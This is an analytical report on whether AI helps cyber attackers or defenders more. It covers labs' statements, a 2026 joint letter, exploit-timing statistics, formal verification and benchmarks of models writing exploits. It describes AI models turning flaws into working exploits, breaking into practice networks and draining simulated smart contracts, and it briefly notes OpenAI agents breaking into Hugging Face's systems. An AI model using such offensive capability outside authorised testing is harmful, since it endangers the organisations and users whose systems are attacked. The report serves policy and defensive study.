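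The plan also covers ordinary people, whom most of the other companies' statements leave out. OpenAI reported that users send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. This is good evidence that people find AI useful for protecting themselves. Telling which side is gaining more would require a count of the scams that criminals write with AI.

### Brockman's "defender's window"

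OpenAI's most direct account of the balance between attackers and defenders is *The Defender's Window*, a blog post by its president, Greg Brockman, from the summer of 2026. Shortly before he wrote it, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman took the incident as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months. He also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates of how much time defenders have.

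The defenders' window is the limited time in which defenders have better AI than most attackers and can fix old weaknesses. Brockman said OpenAI helped to open this window earlier in the year by giving only trusted defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. He said other companies had since released open-weight models with cyber abilities only a few months behind the best, and he expected another such model at the end of August.

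If the lag stays at a few months, each new model gives defenders another few months to find flaws that attackers with open-weight models cannot find yet. But an organization that takes a year to install a fix gains almost nothing from a lead of a few months, however many times it gets one.

Brockman wrote that in the long run AI may shift the economics of security "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders". He gave two examples. OpenAI is starting to train models to write "superhumanly secure code", and its models are good enough at mathematics to help prove that a program is secure, which he says has been intractable for people. More secure new code would eventually help a great deal, but defenders still have to clean up the old bugs and forgotten permissions that he considers the immediate danger.

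Brockman gave his personal website as an example of such a cleanup. He asked ChatGPT, running a publicly available model, to check it. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including a missing setting that would have let attackers forge email from him, and it fixed them over the next hour. He thought many of the problems were probably harmless on their own. This is close to the expert help that Google had hoped to see in every small firm. But Brockman's site is simple and he owns all of it, so he could let the AI move it to a different hosting service immediately. A hospital's technicians would first have to find out which equipment a change might break.

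Brockman wrote that the security community must find ways to "increase the power of defenders faster than that of attackers". This is the right comparison, and the companies seldom make it so plainly, but he did not suggest how to measure it. Most of the post is advice, some of it urging speed and some urging caution. He tells companies to move at "turbo speed", but also to begin automating their handling of alerts with a scan that cannot change anything, and to let people make every decision until they trust the results. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a company that follows the second will use up some of its window.

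### The letter of August 27, 2026

On August 27, more than 100 organizations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. TechInformed later reported more than 150 signatories, among them Hugging Face.

The signatories agree that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and they think that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They set out three principles:

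- Present levels of security will not be enough.
- More defenders should get cyber-capable AI.
- The response has to be collective and global.

The joint letter does not say whether attackers or defenders are ahead. It says that, with decisive action, defenders can use the window to make the digital world "much more secure" than it is now, but it does not predict how attackers will fare. This is a much weaker claim than the one deSouza made in July. Google has now signed the letter, which also says that security teams, particularly in critical infrastructure, have long lacked resources and need a "surge" of them.

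The signatories write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", since no single company should control the future. This is surprising given who signed. In its 2024 roadmap, Google had hoped for a world in which attackers have worse AI than defenders, and in June Anthropic had warned about other companies releasing strong models without safeguards. The signatories' position is closer to what Zuckerberg argued for Meta.

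The requests go to four groups. Every organization should make cyber defense an immediate priority for its leaders, as urgent as an incident that comes before everything except critical business operations. It should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, using cheaper models for broad coverage and the strongest ones for the hardest problems. Where it cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in other ways and check that those protections work.

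The signatories want security companies to keep testing their defenses against the strongest AI, share what they learn, and help operators of critical infrastructure install the tools. They want governments to coordinate the defense, pay for it where essential services lack staff or money, expand trusted access faster, and "impose costs on attackers". They say AI companies should provide "responsible model access", training, hands-on support and "significant funding", and make AI agents traceable so that someone is accountable for what each one does.

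Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments. "Significant funding" could mean any amount. The signatories do suggest that security companies measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are good measures, and the speed of containment could be compared with how fast attackers move. But the signatories give no starting figures or targets and make nobody responsible for collecting the numbers, so a reader in 2027 will be unable to tell whether they did what they called for.

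The signatories do not ask AI companies to delay or withhold a model, or governments to make companies liable for insecure software. Some of them would probably not have signed if the letter had included either request.

Some of the companies have been more specific elsewhere. Six days before the letter, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, though it pays out in Claude usage credits, which cost Anthropic less than cash would. In their December statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves a deadline of the first half of 2027 for moving their own systems to the new standards, and outsiders can hold them to it.

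### The reactions to the letter

*Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) collects comments from people at security companies. The harshest came from John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for industrial and other connected devices. He said a company that releases ever stronger models while warning of disaster within months is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He thought the letter was partly self-serving publicity, and perhaps a way to shift liability from AI developers to the organizations that attackers are about to hit.

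Chris Hughes of Noma Security made a milder version of the same complaint, that many signatories are cloud providers, AI labs and security vendors, which all earn more when businesses spend more on security. SiliconANGLE likewise noted that most of the vendors on the list already sell AI security products. Hughes added that appeals do not change how businesses behave. He thinks market and regulatory incentives, which the letter leaves out, have to make security as important to businesses as revenue and speed.

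The critics have interests too. Gallagher concluded that the only workable answer is automated repair across all connected devices, which is close to his own company's business. A motive also doesn't make a warning false, and both men accept this one. Gallagher called the technical premise sound, and Hughes expects widespread AI-enabled attacks.

Gallagher's more serious objection is to the idea that defenders have an advantage during the window because they can find and fix old flaws. In industrial systems and critical infrastructure, he says, "the current pace of remediation is glacial". Operators have to schedule downtime and coordinate devices, and a machine that fails to come back on can be enormously expensive. Without concrete plans and a budget, he could not imagine those teams improving enough within a few months. The signatories had partly anticipated this with their advice on systems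 that cannot be patched, but those protections also take time and staff to set up. Six weeks later, in October, Anthropic admitted that risk had not fallen enough, which largely supports his view.

Supporters of the letter argue that because everyone faces the danger, the response should be shared. Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, explained that the security company Sophos signed because it has long believed that openness makes defenders stronger and sees cyber defense as a shared responsibility. Diana Kelley, a colleague of Hughes at Noma Security, told Alger that attackers have shared tools and intelligence for decades and that defenders need to collaborate just as well. Their argument for a joint letter has merit because a fix that one organization tests and shares can protect thousands of others at almost no extra cost.

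Aviv Nahum of Above Security read the letter as an admission by AI companies that safeguards on their own models will not protect the rest of the internet. He concluded that defenders should assume attackers have extremely capable AI and plan accordingly. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) says the harder problem is turning AI tools into working defenses, which takes trained staff and sound basic security. If Nahum is right about how quickly attackers will catch up, organizations that lack these will have the least time to prepare.

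### The companies' positions side by side

The table gives each company's most recent clear position. Google has two rows because its executives disagree about the present.

| Who | Claim about today | Claim about the long run | Stated condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Joyce) | Attackers may have the initiative | Hope of a permanent shift to defenders | Closing the exploit window | June 2026 |
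| Google (deSouza) | AI is giving defenders a decisive advantage | None | Knowing one's own network | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | AI speeds up both sides | None | Correct use of AI, prompt patching | Spring and October 2026 |
| Amazon (Betz) | Too early to say | None | None | March 2024 |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | None | Large institutions can hold bad actors in check | Similar models for all, more computing power for defenders | July 2024 |
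| Anthropic (Carlini and colleagues; Anthropic) | Risk has not fallen enough | Defenders will benefit more | Careful releases, quick action | April and October 2026 |
| OpenAI (OpenAI; Brockman) | Defenders have a temporary lead in AI | AI may fundamentally favor defenders | Using the lead before it ends | April and summer 2026 |
| Joint letter (OpenAI) | Essential services are at risk; defenders have new tools | A much more secure digital world is possible | Decisive collective action | August 2026 |

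## The arguments that defenders will gain more

The companies that expect AI to help defenders more than attackers give four main reasons: security tools have helped defenders before, defenders know their own systems, the supply of old flaws can run out, and AI can write new software with fewer flaws. Most of these arguments have the same limitation, because a fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it.

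### The history of fuzzers

Anthropic bases its long-run forecast on a comparison between language models and fuzzers, which record the random inputs that make a program crash. When people first ran fuzzers at large scale, some worried that attackers would find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they did. But fuzzers later became a standard part of defense, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project now runs them on important open-source software.

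The comparison holds only if models share whatever made fuzzers good for defenders. One likely reason is that a fuzzer's output is more useful to defenders than to attackers. A programmer who has the crashing input can often find the faulty line and correct it. An attacker with the same input still has to turn the crash into a working exploit. Fuzzers didn't make that step easier, and it used to take expertise that few people had.

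Claude Mythos Preview can develop exploits as well as find flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that what concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. If fuzzers favored defenders because exploits stayed hard to write, the comparison between fuzzers and AI models fails on the most important point. But models can also write patches, which fuzzers can't. The history of fuzzers is a good reason not to assume that a tool useful to attackers will help them more in the end, but it is a weak reason to expect AI to help defenders more, because models do so much more than fuzzers for both sides.

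Models also find flaws that fuzzers miss. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one real slice gets the reserved number, and the program writes to memory it should not touch. A fuzzer's random inputs almost never produce such a frame, but a careful reader of the code can notice the clash. Carlini and colleagues say every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it. They think the flaw would be hard to exploit.

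Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig raises a different objection on the website of the Zero Day Clock, a campaign about how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. He says that AI is most capable where its work is easy to check, and that "Offense has the cheapest verifier." An attacker learns immediately whether an exploit works, while a defender has to make sure that a patch stops every version of the attack and breaks nothing else. This is a serious problem for fixing flaws but less so for finding them, because defenders can also easily check whether an input crashes a program.

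### What defenders know about their own systems

Google's main argument in 2026 is based on defenders' inside knowledge of their own networks, which deSouza calls "deep context". Google argues that this knowledge used to be scattered across separate security tools and that AI can now combine it. If this is all true, the same model should help a defender more than an intruder, because the defender can give it better information.

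Many organizations do not have that information, even in scattered form. deSouza himself warns of employees who download models and run AI agents without telling their IT department. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), a white paper on how the company protects itself, illustrates how much work deep context takes. Google keeps a central inventory of its systems and tracks which software depends on which. It ranks each flaw by how easily an attacker could reach it and how much damage could follow. For every library (a collection of code that other programs reuse), it records which AI model and version has scanned it. Very few organizations could build all this. The small firms in Google's 2024 paper couldn't, though they could buy part of it.

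AI can supply some of the missing knowledge, as ChatGPT did for Brockman. He could also give it access to his website's control panel to fix the problems it found. Permission may therefore be a bigger advantage for defenders than knowledge, since an intruder who looks everywhere is likely to set off an alarm. But organizations can only give an AI access to systems they remember having. If a former contractor set up a server under a private account, the organization's AI may never find it, while an attacker scanning the internet might.

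Context also matters little in attacks that work the same way on everyone, so having to be "generic", as Venables put it, is no handicap to those attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first recorded evidence of attacks in the first half of the year. A third were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress add-ons. An attacker who can exploit one add-on can try every site that uses it without knowing anything about the owners.

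The argument is most convincing for a large company facing an intruder who wants access to something specific, such as a payment system. That intruder has to learn the network while the defender watches. But an intruder who steals an employee's login can read many of the same internal documents as the defender, and AI makes reading them faster.

### Using up the old flaws

On its security page, Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the company calls for an advantage that "drives vulnerabilities ever closer to zero". The page quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

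1. A program contains a limited number of flaws.
2. AI can find them much faster than people could.
3. Each fix removes a flaw for good.
4. Programmers add new flaws more slowly than defenders remove old ones.

The first two are fairly safe. The third is mostly true, but FFmpeg shows how a program can acquire a flaw later. The mistake in its slice numbering dates from 2003 but did no harm until 2010, when programmers reorganized the code around it. So a scan that finds nothing is out of date after the next substantial change to the code.

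The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because AI also writes code. Suppose a company's programmers add 100 flaws a month and its searches remove 5 percent of the existing flaws each month. The total settles where removals equal additions, at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 flaws. If AI doubles the removal rate to 10 percent, the total settles at 1,000. But if AI also doubles the amount of code the company writes, with as many flaws per line as before, additions rise to 200 a month and the total goes back to 2,000.

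The total number of flaws never reaches zero as long as programmers keep adding new ones. To bring it close to zero, AI also has to make new code much safer. OpenAI is trying to do this by having its Codex tool check changes to the company's own code before deployment. Brockman says the goal is to eliminate "some classes" of flaws from newly written code, which is a much more modest aim than eliminating them all.

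How many flaws are left to find also depends on the model used to search for them, so a defender who fixes everything today's models can find may still have many flaws that next year's models can find. Mozilla fixed the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, then shipped 271 more fixes after Mythos Preview searched the browser. Google scans its code again whenever better models arrive. It also repeats scans with the same model, because a second run may find something the first one missed.

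Brockman's idea of a defenders' window avoids this problem, because defenders only have to remove the flaws that attackers' models will soon be able to find. But they would have to do this again with each new generation of models, and they would always need better models than the attackers have.

### Writing software without the flaws

Memory-safe languages such as Rust make code safer by preventing most programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. Google rewrites code in such languages when it finds whole classes of memory errors. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, recommends the same for critical software, because reducing the supply of flaws lasts longer than patching them faster. Memory-safe languages do not remove every flaw. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in one, which cloud providers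 could use to keep customers' virtual machines apart. These languages let programmers switch off the protection where a program must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places.

Formal verification could offer defenders more. Someone writes a specification of exactly what a program must or must not do. A person or an AI then constructs a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. This work used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make it much cheaper, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, including one a model has made up, and the model has to try again. This would answer part of Epp's objection, since defenders would have a cheap and reliable check of their own.

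In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that AI can formally verify software at large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so each already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to the library. A fuzzer runs such a test on as many inputs as time allows. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the programs behave safely on every input under 64 megabytes, far more inputs than any fuzzer could try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "safely" means that the program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failure of the checks that programmers had written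 into the code.

A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Claude also proved that the compression code in Linux follows its published standard. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, because the standard defines the correct output.

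The guarantees are narrow, however. They apply to 239 entry points, so a program that uses one of the libraries through some other function, or passes in a larger file, gets no guarantee. They also cover only code compiled for RISC-V chips, in a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux. Most servers and PCs use other chips, mainly x86. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) writes that x86 is harder to model, but he announces a proof that covers one x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

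A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, an online shop may show one customer another customer's orders while every line of its code runs normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs, behavior that breaks the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before anyone can prove that a program has no logic bugs.

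In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say they think specifying and modeling have become the bottleneck in formal verification as proofs get easier to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification and welcome what AI has done for it, but they point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Wayne (2026) similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a popular specification language, cannot express some of the properties people care about. This limits how far proof checkers resolve Epp's objection, because even though a computer can easily check a proof, people still have to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior.

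Developers also have to adopt the verified code. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor lists adoption as one of three barriers, along with missing tools and high costs, and expects AI to help with many but not all of them. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes describes a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified on their own, but the library protects only programs whose developers switch to it. In the short run, Claude's bug fixes in Anthropic's project will probably improve security more than the proofs, because people with ordinary chips also benefit once they install the fixes.

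### The patch gap

Users are exposed when an attacker needs less time to get a working exploit than defenders need to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix. If both sides start at the same moment,

days exposed = (days to find + days to fix + days to install) − days to exploit

whenever the result is above zero. If the maker releases the fix on the day of disclosure and attackers learn of the flaw only then, finding and fixing are already done, and only the installation time counts.

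In its white paper, Google says AI has made attackers faster. It cites the Zero Day Clock, where the average time between disclosure and first exploit fell from 1.3 years to 1.6 days. The table below illustrates what that fall would mean for a flaw if those averages applied to it. The table assumes that the fix is ready at disclosure and uses invented installation times.

| Time to exploit | Time to install | Time exposed |
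|---|---|---|
| 1.3 years (475 days) | 30 days | None |
| 1.6 days | 30 days | 28.4 days |
| 1 hour | 30 days | Almost 30 days |
| 1.6 days | 3 days | 1.4 days |
| 1.6 days | 1 day | None |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 23 hours |

An organization that installs fixes on a 30-day cycle used to have more than a year to spare, but it is now exposed for almost the whole cycle, so it would be hardly worse off if attackers sped up further, from 1.6 days to an hour. An organization that installs fixes within a day would lose much more from that change. Slow organizations can therefore gain a great deal by installing fixes faster, even if attackers keep getting faster.

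### What the Zero Day Clock measures

The illustration depends on figures that are much weaker than they look. Epp created the Clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*, and most major technology and security companies have signed its call to action. According to Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the project takes only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5 percent of all published flaws, and groups them by the year in their official identification number. For each flaw, it counts the days from publication in the US government's vulnerability database to the first recorded exploitation. It then drops the highest and lowest 5 percent and averages the rest.

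The average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 487 days, or 1.3 years, for 2020. For 2026, *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) quoted an average of 1.6 days in March. The 2026 average was 2.4 days in May, based on only 44 flaws, and minus 23 hours by August, according to *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026). The average can be negative because some attacks come before publication.

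The biggest problem is that attackers have had years to exploit flaws from 2020 and only months to exploit flaws from 2026. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers exploit a third of each year's flaws after 1 day, a third after 100 days and a third after 1,000 days. Once all the attacks have happened, the average time to exploitation is 367 days. But two months after the flaws are published, only the fastest third of attacks have happened, and the average is 1 day. The Clock would show a large fall even though attackers had not become any faster.

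The older averages are probably too high as well. The Clock treats the date a flaw entered the US government's catalog of exploited flaws as the date of exploitation, but the catalog only began in November 2021. Attackers may have used a flaw from 2018 for years before anyone listed it. The project tries to correct this with dates from a database of exploits, but Jericho, who works on a competing commercial database, says hardly anyone systematically tracked exploitation in those years.

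Jericho also objects to the starting date, because a flaw can be public knowledge well before it appears in the official database. An attack between those two dates then looks like a zero-day. He writes that the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while his own database had 89. Google's threat researchers counted 78 that year, so Google's white paper relies on a source that conflicts with the company's own data.

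Even if the averages were right, most of the fall came too early for AI to be the main cause. The Clock's average fell from 830 days for flaws from 2018 to 304 days for flaws from 2021, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. By 2025 the average was 21 days. Yet in March 2026, Anthropic's best public model could still hardly ever turn a Firefox flaw into an exploit. AI may have helped attackers with easier targets before then, but the Clock's figures cannot separate AI's effect from that of other causes.

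Garrity's figures are a useful check on the Clock because VulnCheck is one of its main data sources. He grouped flaws by when the first evidence of attacks appeared, so he included old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use. By this count, the median time from publication to exploitation was 120 days in 2025, compared with zero in the Clock, and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Garrity also found that the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in comparable earlier periods.

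Garrity finds that attackers became faster overall, but his median also has a weakness, because it could fall even if attackers work no faster. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent in half a year, so new flaws make up a larger share of those attackers can choose from. He thinks it is too early to say how many of the newest flaws attackers will eventually use.

Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that AI can speed up attackers. They gave models recent security fixes and asked for exploits of the flaws those fixes remove. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It also produced eight from 21 Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each. A real attack would take more work, because the researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the browser and the Windows exploits need an existing account on the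 machine.

But writing an exploit was often fast before AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reported that more than 70 percent of the exploits in its dataset took 31 days or less to develop. The long averages for old flaws must therefore include a lot of time when attackers had not bothered to write an exploit, or had one and did not use it. AI can shorten the writing to hours, but attackers still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Google may well be right that AI makes attackers faster, but the Clock's figures are weak evidence for it.

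### Which step AI has to shorten

When attackers find a flaw first, defenders gain most from finding it sooner, because they cannot install a fix that does not exist. Attackers often do find the most serious flaws first. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which draws on repair records from 10,000 organizations, followed 52 high-profile flaws and found that attackers had used half of them before public disclosure. Organizations fixed 88 percent of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them. Qualys sells software for managing such repairs. The figures for ordinary flaws would be lower, since the 52 became famous because attackers used them.

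When defenders find a flaw first, attackers often start working on an exploit when they see the fix. AI has to shorten the delay between that moment and when users install the fix, and writing patches faster does not help with that. For an open-source program, the delay can begin before users can get the fix. In the cases Xiao and colleagues studied, Firefox's developers had typically put a fix into their public source code 19 days before they released a version containing it. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had an exploit for one of these flaws 18 days before users could get the fix. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly releases of small updates, which shortens this delay without AI.

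Organizations then have to install the patch. Microsoft's service for automatically updating company computers takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think this is faster than most. The US cybersecurity agency now recommends installing some urgent fixes within three days, according to Garrity. Organizations wait largely because a bad patch can bring down their systems. AI could help by testing each patch and watching for problems after it is installed. Google uses agents to check that patches work and automatically reverses any that disrupt a service, but it also built its data centers so that it can patch much of the equipment while it is running.

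Many organizations also save time by postponing patches that seem unlikely to matter, and AI makes this riskier. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and produced a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Defenders who rely on such ratings will need new ones that take AI into account, or will need to install more patches quickly.

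Legacy equipment is hard to protect because the delay has little to do with how fast anyone can find a flaw or write a fix. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows, must run continuously, or use software that only the manufacturer can change. If a power plant services a controller once a year, AI could find a flaw and write a fix in an hour, but the controller could still be exposed for most of the year. Yearly maintenance would have been enough with the Clock's old average of 475 days, but with an average of 1.6 days, the controller would be exposed for 363 days. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may never be a fix.

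AI may also be worse at examining such equipment. Schneier points out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models perform best on software like what they were trained on, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. Unusual industrial software is harder for attackers' models too, which gives its operators some protection for now. But better models may remove that protection long before the operators replace the equipment. Until they replace it, they have to keep it off the internet, limit who can reach it, and watch it for intruders. AI can help with the monitoring, and deSouza assigns that job to AI agents in environments that nobody can patch.

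## What controlled tests of the models show

How quickly attackers can exploit the flaw revealed by a newly published fix depends partly on how well their models write exploits. AI companies measure this and other skills in controlled tests, where a model works on a practice network or a copy of software instead of a real target. The main types of test resemble the work of different people.

| Test design | What the model has to do | Whose skill it measures |
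|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Recover a hidden piece of text from a deliberately weak system | Both sides' |
| Reproducing known flaws | Trigger a flaw, given a description of it | Both sides' |
| Developing exploits | Turn a flaw into control of a program or machine | Mostly attackers', though defenders use exploits to show which flaws are dangerous |
| Simulated networks | Break into a protected part of a practice company network | Attackers' |
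| Writing patches | Remove a flaw without breaking the program | Defenders' |

### Puzzles and known flaws

OpenAI reported that scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. Anthropic uses Cybench, a public collection of such puzzles. In October 2025, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of them when given ten attempts at each, up from 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7, released that February.

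In one puzzle, Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes to extract a piece of malware from a recording of network traffic and decode it. Anthropic thinks a skilled person would have needed at least an hour. Defenders do this kind of work after a break-in, while other puzzles resemble the break-in itself. A rising score therefore shows that models are getting better at security work in general, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more. Puzzles are also easier than real software in one way, because every puzzle has a solution.

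CyberGym, another public test, uses known flaws in real open-source programs. The model gets a general description of a flaw and has to trigger it. Developers do this to confirm a report and check that their fix works, while attackers do it as a first step toward an exploit. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 percent of the flaws when limited to $2 per flaw, and 66.7 percent when given 30 tries at each, which cost about $45 per flaw in total.

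If each try had an independent 28.9 percent chance of success, 30 tries would have reproduced more than 99.9 percent of the flaws (1 − 0.711^30). The actual share was much lower because some flaws were far harder for the model than others. Repeated tries therefore help an attacker less than they would if each try were independent, at least until a better model comes out.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that by July 2026 a Microsoft system had scored 96 percent on CyberGym, according to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security* (2026). The system combines OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft's first model built for cybersecurity. Suleyman said it beat systems using competitors' models and cost nearly half as much as Microsoft's previous setup. Channel Insider points out that the combined score does not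 show how well Microsoft's model would do alone. Microsoft built the system for defenders, but the ability to reproduce known flaws would help attackers too.

When several models score near the maximum on a test, their scores no longer show how much they differ in ability. The research group Epoch AI concluded that this had hidden how much better Claude Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The difference became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

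### From a crash to a working exploit

Triggering a flaw often does nothing worse than crash a program. One of Anthropic's internal tests shows how far that is from an exploit. Researchers run each model on about 1,000 open-source projects, once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. They then grade the worst crash it can cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Carlini and colleagues reported these results in April 2026:

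| Model | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as the earlier models. It also completely took over ten fully patched programs, while the earlier models took over none. Developers would want to fix nearly all of the roughly 600 flaws behind the crashes, but an attacker could immediately use only about ten. By that count the model is more useful to defenders, although an attacker needs only one exploit to break into any one of those ten programs.

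Anthropic's Firefox test measured only how well the models could turn known flaws into exploits. The researchers used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version of Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and partly succeeded another 29 times.

Academic researchers soon produced harder public tests. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, like an attacker who has just read a published patch. One of V8's main defenses, meant to contain the damage from such flaws, stays on. A program checks 16 separate steps toward full control, so a model can earn credit for partial progress.

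In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly get past that defense. It gained full control using 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained full control under the same conditions, though one did so with two flaws when it used a proprietary harness.

A little over three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The flaws were old and public, so OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training. It then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra gained full control much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized.

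ExploitGym is broader, with 898 old flaws in V8, Linux and many other open-source projects. In the standard version, a model has two hours to exploit each flaw, and several common protections are turned off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17 percent), and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2 percent). Mythos Preview also broke in 69 times through a different flaw from the intended one, which a real attacker would count as a success but the test does not.

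OpenAI's later scores are higher. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI reported 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, and 32.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Companies run such tests with their own tools, so small differences between companies' models mean little. The rise from 2 percent to nearly half within a year is probably too large for differences in tools to explain.

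Anthropic also measures attacks by how much money they steal. Its SCONE-bench test uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The May 2026 version had 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited, and each model tried to steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded with all 12 when given eight tries at each, and took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues found that the simulated takings of Claude models since Opus 4.5 had doubled every 0.7 months. That growth rate is much less certain than Mythos Preview's 12 successes, because a single large contract can greatly change the total when there are only 12.

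### The short life of a defensive advantage

In March 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was good news for defenders, even if attackers had the same model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model finds 100 flaws in a program and can exploit two of them. The developers can repair all 100, while an attacker who relies on the model gets two ways in. If the next model also finds 100 but can exploit 60, the developers gain nothing, while the attacker has 60 ways in instead of two.

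The gap between Opus 4.6's skill at finding flaws and its skill at writing exploits mainly protected defenders against people who couldn't write exploits themselves. An expert could take a flaw the model had found and write the exploit by hand.

The statement held for about a month. Carlini and colleagues had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before they announced it on April 7, so people inside Anthropic may have known that the gap was closing soon after the company described it. The statement was explicitly about Opus 4.6 "currently" and was probably true. But a defender who relied on it would have been planning around the limits of one released model when its successor already existed.

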